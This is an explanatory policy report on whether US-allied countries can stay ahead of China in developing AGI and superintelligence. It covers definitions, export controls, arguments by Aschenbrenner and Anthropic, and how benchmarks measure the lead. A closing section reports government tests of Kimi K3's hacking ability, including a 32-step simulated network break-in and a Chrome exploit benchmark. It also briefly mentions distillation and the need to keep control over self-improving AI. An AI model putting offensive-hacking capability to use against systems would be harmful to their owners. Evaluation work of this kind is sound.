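# Can US-Allied Countries Stay Ahead in Developing Artificial General Intelligence and Superintelligence?

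## What would it mean to stay ahead?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Companies in the United States and China are working towards AGI. The American companies currently have the most capable models and depend on firms in partner countries for their chips. In this report, "US-allied countries" means the United States and the partners it relies on in AI, chiefly Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and other European states. "Allied" is a loose term here, since the United States has no defence treaty with Taiwan.

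Many American policymakers and companies want the lead over China to last until AGI and beyond. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *2028* (2026) that AI will soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and to alter the balance of power among nations, so the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. Whether they can depends partly on where the finish line is and what counts as being ahead, both of which the debate often leaves vague.

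### AGI and superintelligence

The term AGI comes from a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, in which Mark Gubrud described AI that would rival the human brain and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), and Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book.

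Developers and researchers have since defined AGI at very different levels of capability. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In leaked internal documents described by Gizmodo, the company's threshold is a system that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, requires only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires a model to match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception. A more demanding definition appears in *AGI*, a short briefing by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all work that isn't physical and do it as well as experts, even on complicated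 projects lasting several months.

A model could reach one of these thresholds years before another, especially since its abilities are uneven. Genewein and colleagues expect the first system that matches the median human in every area to already be superhuman at many tasks.

The disagreement became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers have no generally accepted test. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that AGI came much earlier, with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended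 range of things. In his view, a system can be general without being very good, as the early language models were, or superhuman but narrow, like a pocket calculator. Joscha Bach, a longtime AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet to learn.

Who is winning depends on which of these opinions is right. If Agüera y Arcas is right, Chinese labs have also had AGI for years, and getting there first brought the Americans little. If Brockman is right, an American company has just reached AGI and the contest is now about superintelligence. On METR's definition, the race to AGI may still be open.

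Some heads of leading AI companies are dissatisfied with the term AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "not a super useful term" in 2025. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) notes that the principles Altman published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the company's charter had. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has "always disliked" the term and prefers "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 2026) explains that he means machines with Nobel-level ability in many fields that can work on their own without stopping.

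Definitions of superintelligence also vary. METR's briefing describes it as AI more capable at intellectual tasks than all skilled humans, which leaves open whether a large team of them could still do better. Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that would, at minimum, reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The choice of definition matters for a race because a higher threshold gives a follower longer to catch up. The issue now concerns AI developers as well as theorists. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

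### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any model has reached. A developer needs chips, data and research ideas to make one.

The chips are specialised processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers link them together in data centres, the largest of which now hold hundreds of thousands, to supply the processing power called compute. The data consists of text, computer code and images, and increasingly of material that models generate by practising on tasks. The ideas are about how to design a model and train it without wasting compute. Chinese labs have relied on one called "mixture of experts", in which only part of the model processes each fragment of text, making a very large model cheaper to run.

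Training begins with random values for the model's weights, a vast set of numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. Software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more likely. Over trillions of words, the weights come to encode grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, because predicting text well requires both. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks where software can check the result, such as maths problems or code, reinforcing whatever led to success.

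The developer then runs the model for users, which also takes compute. Each word of an answer requires another pass of calculation, and a model that works on a problem for hours uses far more compute than one that replies immediately. A company therefore has to divide its chips between building its next model and serving the current one.

Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model without paying for the training again, which is why developers guard it. Most leading American models are closed, meaning the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers pay to send requests. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) notes that many Chinese labs release their weights with detailed technical reports. American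 companies also release open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, but these are not their makers' strongest.

A company or its government can cut a customer off from a closed model overnight, but neither can recall open weights that people around the world have copied. A rival can still reproduce some of a closed model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them, a technique called distillation.

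Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods, has grown about tenfold a year. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much compute and spending on AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5, so the compute used in the largest training runs has roughly quadrupled annually. Better methods have also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year, which brings the combined growth to about elevenfold (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25). Genewein and colleagues warn that each factor is uncertain and consider tenfold a conservative figure.

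### Who is on each side

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and xAI also train large models. Microsoft and Amazon supply data centres and money. Nvidia, also American, designs most of the chips.

The allies contribute mainly further down the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chips, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Anthropic cites both companies, along with Nvidia, to explain the democracies' lead in compute, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply tools and materials.

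The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai (GLM), Alibaba (Qwen) and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The first three are specialist AI companies, while Alibaba and ByteDance are internet giants with large businesses to draw on. Huawei leads the effort to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones.

Among the allied countries, only the United States has developers at the frontier. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, from July 2026, covers notable AI companies in the others: Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Preferred Networks and Sakana in Japan, and Naver in South Korea. Most of them don't compete on having the world's best model. Mistral and Cohere let businesses use AI without handing their data to an American company, and Naver's model is built for the Korean market. Sakana claims that its Fugu Ultra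 can match Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, but Fugu Ultra uses American labs' models as interchangeable parts and would lose much of its strength if those labs withdrew access. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

Nothing from the autumn of 2026 suggests that this has changed. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (September 2026) concludes that no middle power (an influential country other than the United States or China) can match either of them in AI on its own. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in late October, describes much of the world as dependent on the US government's whims for access to the best models. For now, an allied lead in models is an American lead that depends on factories in allied countries.

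### Four ways to be ahead

Being ahead in AI can mean having the best released model, the best unreleased model, the most compute, or the widest use of AI. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another.

Released models are the easiest to compare because outsiders can test them, but who is ahead depends on the test. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a comparison of front-end coding, which means building what a user sees on a web page. Some releases are now also partial. Anthropic first gave Mythos only to selected organisations, and in June 2026 the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign access for a time.

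A company's best unreleased model may be well ahead of anything its customers can use. Within days of the claims about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. Unreleased models matter more than released ones to who reaches AGI first, because a developer will have AGI before it sells it and can use it for further research in the meantime. But outsiders know least about these models. A comparison of released models understates the American lead if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese companies do, and overstates it if Chinese companies wait longer.

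Compute matters separately from model quality. Amodei's "country of geniuses" needs a large population, and because a trained model can be copied perfectly, the number of copies at work depends on the number of chips available to run them. If China and the United States had the same model on the same day, but one had ten times the compute, that country could run ten times as many copies or let each think for longer, and would probably soon pull ahead. The Americans are far ahead in spending, at least. Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, compared with Alibaba's plan to spend about $53 billion over three years.

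Finally, adoption is the use of AI across an economy or government, as distinct from the ability to build it. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are mostly competing on adoption rather than trying to reach AGI first, although DeepSeek and Alibaba do describe AGI as a goal. National programmes promote the use of AI in manufacturing, health care and public services, and the open-weight strategy has spread Chinese models abroad. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, they have overtaken American ones in total downloads. That count somewhat overstates China's position because it excludes the strongest American models, which are closed and cannot be downloaded. American companies still earn far more from the use of their models. But if Chan is right about Beijing's aims, the United States could reach AGI first while China gains more from the AI that both countries already have.

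### Measuring a lead in time

Analysts usually express a lead in months, but that number can mean two different things. Suppose two hypothetical labs, Alder and Birch, use a test on which better models score higher. Alder's best model scores 60 in January 2030 and 80 in January 2031. Birch's best model reaches 60 in January 2031.

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. Alder was at 60 a year earlier, so this gap is twelve months, however fast Birch improves from now on. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which here is 80. If Birch gains 40 points a year, it will get there in July 2031, and the gap is six months. If it gains only 10 points a year, perhaps because it has run short of chips, it will get there in January 2033, and the gap is two years.

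When someone reports that Chinese models are several months behind, the figure normally measures how long ago US models reached the level Chinese models have now, because measuring how long Chinese models will take to reach the current US level requires a forecast or a wait. But estimating how long the United States would have AGI to itself requires the second measure, starting from the moment it reaches AGI, which may not have come yet. The two measures match only if Chinese models cover the same range of improvement as quickly as US models did. More chips for US developers would slow Chinese progress relative to US progress, and easy copying would speed it up.

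The same lead in months also means a larger gap in effective compute when growth is faster. At the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer six months behind on the same path has about a third of the leader's effective compute. If growth sped up to a hundredfold a year, a developer six months behind would have a tenth.

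## Why do some expect the allied democracies to keep the lead?

The best-known advocates of an allied lead expect the United States and its partners to stay ahead until AGI and beyond if they keep advanced chips, and in some versions of the argument research secrets, from China. They don't think the lead will last by itself. Two insiders in the American AI industry gave the argument its present form in 2024.

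### From *Situational Awareness* to the "entente"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on how to control superhuman AI, published the book-length *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after the company fired him. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he projected from trends in compute, spending and methods that AGI would arrive by about 2027. He expected AI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later.

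In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the book, Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, well dug in, and the coalition barely matched its numbers but had technology 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead of decades. He thinks it could even overcome nuclear deterrence, for example by locating submarines that are now too quiet to find.

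The comparison is weakest on production. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained its crews, whereas a country with superintelligence would begin with designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would soon build the factories too, so his argument depends on a second forecast as well as the first.

He thought China could still compete. Chinese firms could probably make adequate AI chips, he believed, perhaps two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the money, and electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. In a decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. He thought the main American advantage was in methods, which might soon be worth as much as having a cluster of chips ten or even a hundred times larger. But the labs guarded their methods so carelessly that a spy could learn them at San Francisco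 parties. In another chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he warned that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente", or loose alliance, of democracies. They would secure their own chip supply, scale up quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. An advantage, "even just a temporary one", would give them military superiority, which they could use to pressure adversaries. They would also share the benefits of AI with countries that backed them, until even their adversaries would do better to join than to compete. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher, quotes this proposal at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) in order to attack it. In another passage, which North (2025) quotes sceptically, Amodei hoped that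 democracies could turn their superiority in AI "into a durable advantage".

The idea also had support outside the labs. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues urged the United States to work "very hard with allies to secure democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Their co-authors were Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND. The idea's supporters are a small circle, though, and Amodei thanks both Cuéllar and Matheny for comments on his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

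In that essay, coalition members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also help defend one another and would have to renounce AI-powered repression at home. Any country that met the standards could join, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Amodei suggests that a country left three years behind could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

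The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan adds a more commercial aim, which Anthropic quotes as "promoting the export of the American AI technology stack", meaning everything from chips to applications. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, by the consultancy American Global Strategies, makes a fuller case for this. It argues that the United States must win "the race for global adoption" on quantity and price as well as performance, because China is giving good models away. Anthropic supports exports to countries other than China. Some also defend selling chips to China as a way to spread American technology, but Amodei wants to stop those sales.

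### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made the most specific version of the argument in a paper published in May 2026. The company expects transformative AI by 2028, and the paper describes two scenarios for that year.

In the first scenario, American policymakers have tightened export controls, stopped most smuggling and curbed distillation. Every frontier lab is American, and US models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap growing. China does not get the equivalent of a major 2028 US release until 2029 or 2030. The world economy depends on American AI, and the lead helps America stay ahead. It attracts partners, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules. It also keeps talented researchers coming to the US, where the best work is being done, and gives Washington leverage over Beijing.

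In the second scenario, policymakers have left loopholes in the controls open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers also get further into critical infrastructure abroad. Huawei and Alibaba data centres offering cheap, slightly inferior models spread through poorer countries. China can export its own older chips because it runs American ones at home.

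Anthropic counts the second scenario as a failure even though the United States still has the best models in it. So Anthropic cares about the size of the lead, and by that standard the present lead is too small. In May 2026 the company estimated that US models were "at least several months ahead", which is close to the gap in the second scenario.

Anthropic says only that "it may be possible to lock in" a larger lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States and its allies act. It gives no calculation for that range. It also describes the range as a forward-looking gap, while estimates of today's lead are usually backward-looking, so part of the increase from several months to 12 or 24 would come from measuring the lead differently.

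Anthropic sets three conditions for keeping the lead. Governments must stop Chinese labs from getting American chips through smuggling or foreign data centres, and close the gaps in controls on chipmaking equipment. They must deter distillation, for instance by making it clearly illegal and helping American labs share information about it. And they should promote American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers establish themselves in fewer markets. Anthropic cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave America with roughly eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector.

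### Why they want the lead

Fear of authoritarian power is the main reason. Rulers have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and Anthropic argues that AI may remove this limit on repression. Aschenbrenner imagines a robotic police force programmed to obey one leader. No one would be left to stage a coup, so the dictatorship would be permanent. He wants to preserve societies that can find out what the right values are and correct their mistakes. He says he doesn't know what those values are, and that his case doesn't rest on democracies having better ones.

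In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat of this kind. He ranks democracies that lead in AI next, because they could turn the same tools on their own citizens, and he also lists AI companies.

An allied lead would do more against Chinese power abroad than against repression in China. Amodei concedes that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome" there. North objects that authoritarian governments can do great harm with primitive AI, and that they already control the airwaves and phones that better AI would need to reach their citizens.

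Proponents also want time for safety work. Aschenbrenner thinks developers might need to pause for six months in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", when AI is rapidly improving AI, to check that they can still control it. If its rival didn't pause, a country that started 24 months ahead would still be 18 months ahead afterward, while one that started two months ahead would be four months behind. Amodei similarly calls the lead a "buffer" that democracies can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully.

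But if the democracies use months of their lead to develop AI more cautiously, they can't also use those months to maintain military superiority. American companies might refuse to slow down at all, since they are racing one another as well as China. To address this, Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies. Tegmark thinks the plan to stay ahead defeats itself, because an American race for AGI would push China to race too, and both sides would cut corners on safety.

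Third, some hope that a lead would bring bargaining power. Aschenbrenner considers a treaty between equals unstable, since whoever broke it first might gain a decisive advantage. He would rather the United States lead and then enforce safety norms, as it did when it offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building bombs. Anthropic supports AI safety talks with Chinese experts and expects the talks to go best when the American advantage is large.

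### Who gains from the argument

Many who argue about the lead have money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so keeping chips from them helps its business. A few months before its paper appeared, it publicly accused three of them of copying its models. The Decoder considers the paper's timing deliberate, since it came out while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip controls. When Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, The Decoder reported that some critics accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition, and others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

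When his book came out, Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on his thesis, as Lawfare noted at the time. The fund later reached over $1.5 billion, according to a course page at Aalborg University.

Nvidia has the opposite interest. It opposes strict controls, which reduce its revenue by blocking chip sales to China. Amodei compares the case for such sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings.

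These interests are a reason to check the claims, though they don't make them false. Amodei also asks for some policies that would cost his company money, such as giving the government the power to block the release of dangerous models.

### The argument in eight premises

Put together from these texts, the case for expecting the allies to keep the lead runs as follows.

1. The allies lead now. Anthropic claims a substantial lead in compute and a smaller one in models. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported both an estimate of six to nine months from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, and a much bleaker view from Stanford's AI Index, that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage.
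2. Compute decides who leads. More chips allow larger models and also more experiments, which lead to better methods. Anthropic therefore regards better methods as a multiplier of compute and no substitute for it.
3. Export controls can hold. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that they "appear to mostly just work". In May his company called China's evasion of them "an open secret". Both can be true if the controls slow China without stopping it.
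4. The allies can keep their ideas and models from leaking. RAND, in a sequel to its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, considers ideas much harder to contain than weights, since they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.
5. The leading researchers will stay. Anthropic expects talent to gravitate to the frontier, but grants that Chinese labs already have world-class people.
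6. The allies will hold together. American controls depend on the cooperation of the partners that make the chips and the chipmaking tools.
7. AI that does AI research will compound the lead. Each generation of models helps to build the next, and Amodei fears a "runaway advantage" for whoever gets there first.
8. China cannot upset the lead, whether by a national effort, by retaliation or by finding another technical route.

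The conclusion doesn't need all eight premises, but it does require that the allies have some advantage now, in chips if not in models, and that China can't overturn it. Beyond that, Anthropic and Aschenbrenner rely on different premises. Anthropic's argument requires compute to be decisive, the controls to hold and the allies to stick together. If any of these fails, Chinese labs either get enough chips or can do without them. Leaked methods and departing researchers would do less harm, because a rival that learned an American technique would still lack the chips to make full use of it. Aschenbrenner thought China might well get enough chips, so his argument depends on labs keeping their methods secret and retaining the researchers who know them.

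Stolen weights would damage both versions, though a thief would still need chips to run many copies of the model.

AI's ability to do AI research adds to the case that the allied democracies will reach AGI first, but it matters much more afterwards, since a lead of a few months at AGI might become overwhelming or irrelevant by the time superintelligence arrives. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the effect on the lead as an open dispute. Some expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly, while others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive.

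Anthropic's argument needs six premises to hold, counting the one that model weights stay safe, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise independently had a four-in-five chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about a quarter (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The premises are not independent, which raises the figure somewhat, because a government that enforces its chip controls well is also more likely to protect its labs. The allies could also stay ahead even if the argument failed, for example because Beijing never made AGI a priority.

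The case also depends on AGI coming soon. In a footnote to *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that denying China chips can delay the country by no more than a few years, because it will eventually make its own. He would withhold them even if AGI were further off, since he thinks China will build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy them. But the controls can preserve the lead until AGI only if it arrives before that industry catches up. After the Paris AI summit of 2025, Anthropic said very powerful AI would arrive possibly in 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

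## How far ahead are US models today?

The argument that US-allied countries can stay ahead assumes that they are ahead now, and in models they are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that every model at the frontier of its index of general ability since 2023 came from the United States. The size of the lead is less certain. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some commentators judged it level with the best American models, while others put it six weeks, five months or more than eight months behind. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how they measured the gap.

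### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. A single benchmark can be very misleading. In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, compared Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with OpenAI's GPT-5. Kimi scored 89.3% and GPT-5 scored 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. The gap was smaller on MMLU-Pro partly because both models were near the maximum score, which left little room for a difference to show.

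The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks. Its method, item response theory, comes from the statistics of exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's general capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and a slope *s*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

This is a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, one at 155 would score 73%, and one at 160 would score 88%. Going from 165 to 170 would raise the score only from 95% to 98%, because the curve flattens near the top.

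A program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by finding the values that most closely reproduce all the models' benchmark scores. If strong models do badly on a benchmark, the program assigns it a high difficulty, and doing well on it counts for more. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as enough other models' results link those tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmarks for each model, and every model's estimated capability can shift slightly when new results come in.

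The fit does not determine the scale, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under four weeks of American progress.

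### Other yardsticks

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) also combines benchmarks, but its staff choose the weights. In the June 2026 version of its Intelligence Index, professional work tasks counted for 20%, work in a computer terminal for 16% and banking tasks for 14%. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the total, and regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability. Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August 2026, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but the top two models in the world scored 53 on a new version introduced a month later.

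Arena rates models by people's preferences. A user compares answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and the winning model's rating rises as a chess player's would. A model rated 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of being picked. This works well for qualities users can judge at a glance, such as whether a web page looks good, but less well for qualities such as whether a long program is secure. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because the index requires scores between 0 and 1.

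Stanford's AI Index, which compares Arena ratings, put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in early 2026. That percentage is hard to interpret because the ratings' zero point is arbitrary. With ratings of around 1,500, it amounts to about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the preceding year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). If that figure comes from benchmark scores, the gap may have narrowed partly because the tests have become too easy.

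Like Epoch AI, CAISI uses item response theory, but it applies the method to individual tasks and borrows its units from chess ratings. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with the UK AI Security Institute, a 400-point gain multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of equally hard tasks would solve 91% of them after a 400-point gain.

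### Fewer months, but denser ones

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The lag has since shortened.

The table below covers five Chinese models, each of which had China's highest ECI score when it came out. For each one, the record-setting American model that scored just above it gives a lower limit for the backward-looking gap, and the one that scored just below it gives an upper limit. The scores are Epoch AI's as of 1 September 2026.

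| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Months behind | Points behind the best US model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 7.5–8.0 | 6.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0–6.4 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 | 5.2 |

The gap fell from nearly eight months to about five. The gap in points widened until May, because American models were improving unusually fast, and narrowed only with Kimi K3. The AI blogger thezvi makes the same observation in *On Kimi K3*, writing that the gap is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". Each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, or nearly two months, so the overall fall in months is more reliable than the difference between any two rows.

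CAISI's best-known estimate, from its April 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, is longer. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed. The ECI gives a similar lag for that model, eight and a half to ten and a half months. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released the same week, scored nearly two points higher on the ECI and was only five to six months behind. So eight months was probably a fair estimate of DeepSeek's lag but too long for China's.

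Other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. This has been nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months and eight ECI points since January 2026. But eight points is about seven months of progress at the usual rate, so the four-month figure probably depends on a more generous way of matching open models to earlier closed ones.

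The UK institute tested only hacking ability. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that it found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. On 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Long tasks matter more to the race because serious hacking and AI research both require a model to work for hours without losing track of the task.

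### One model, three gaps

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot said K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 overall. But K3 ranked first on Arena for front-end coding, and Axios declared in *China just erased America's AI lead* that the "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone".

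scaling01 worked out the gap in several ways. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 49 and 37 days earlier. That makes K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, with a central estimate of about 1.5.

K3's ECI score falls between those of two older models, GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. scaling01 based this estimate on a provisional score of 155.5, but Epoch AI's later figure of 157.3 also falls between the two models.

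K3 and Opus 4.8 score about the same on both indices. Opus 4.8 is less than half a point ahead on the ECI, and K3 is slightly ahead on the Artificial Analysis index. The indices differ more on when an American model first passed K3. On the ECI, an OpenAI model had done so by early March. On the Artificial Analysis index, the first was Fable 5, in June. Most of the three-and-a-half-month difference between the two estimates therefore comes from how the indices rate OpenAI's spring models.

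The longest estimate is about eight months, measured from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April to the projected date when Moonshot matches it. Mythos Preview was clearly stronger than K3, but Epoch AI had no score for it. scaling01 therefore converted Anthropic's own version of the index and got an ECI of about 161, with a likely range of 158 to 166. On the provisional scores, K3 was 5.5 points behind. Moonshot's models have gained about 13.8 points a year, so at that rate the company would need almost five more months to catch up, on top of the 3.3 months that had already passed since the announcement.

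scaling01's fitted trend lines give slightly more, 8.6 months for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai. Both would reach the level of Mythos Preview in the last days of December 2026. A line through the best Chinese models as a group gives 11 months. Epoch AI has since raised K3's score by nearly two points and that of Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview, by about two and a half, so the forecast would hardly change.

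The six-week figure describes everyday usefulness, and the five-month figure describes general ability. The forecast of eight or more months is the least certain because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. But it is the right one to compare with Anthropic's goal of 12 to 24 months, since both concern the future, and even the 11-month version of the forecast falls short of that goal.

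People who tried K3 mostly placed it near the ECI's estimate. thezvi put it at least four months behind and guessed six. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, found it about as good in coding sessions as the best public models of the first quarter of 2026. Axios's claim that the US lead had disappeared relied mainly on Arena's rankings, which are weak evidence of how well models do difficult work.

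### Kimi K3 as a hacker

The two government institutes tested K3 within a week of its release and found a larger gap. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a break-in at a company with about 20 networked machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven.

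The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. The most serious result is being able to run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

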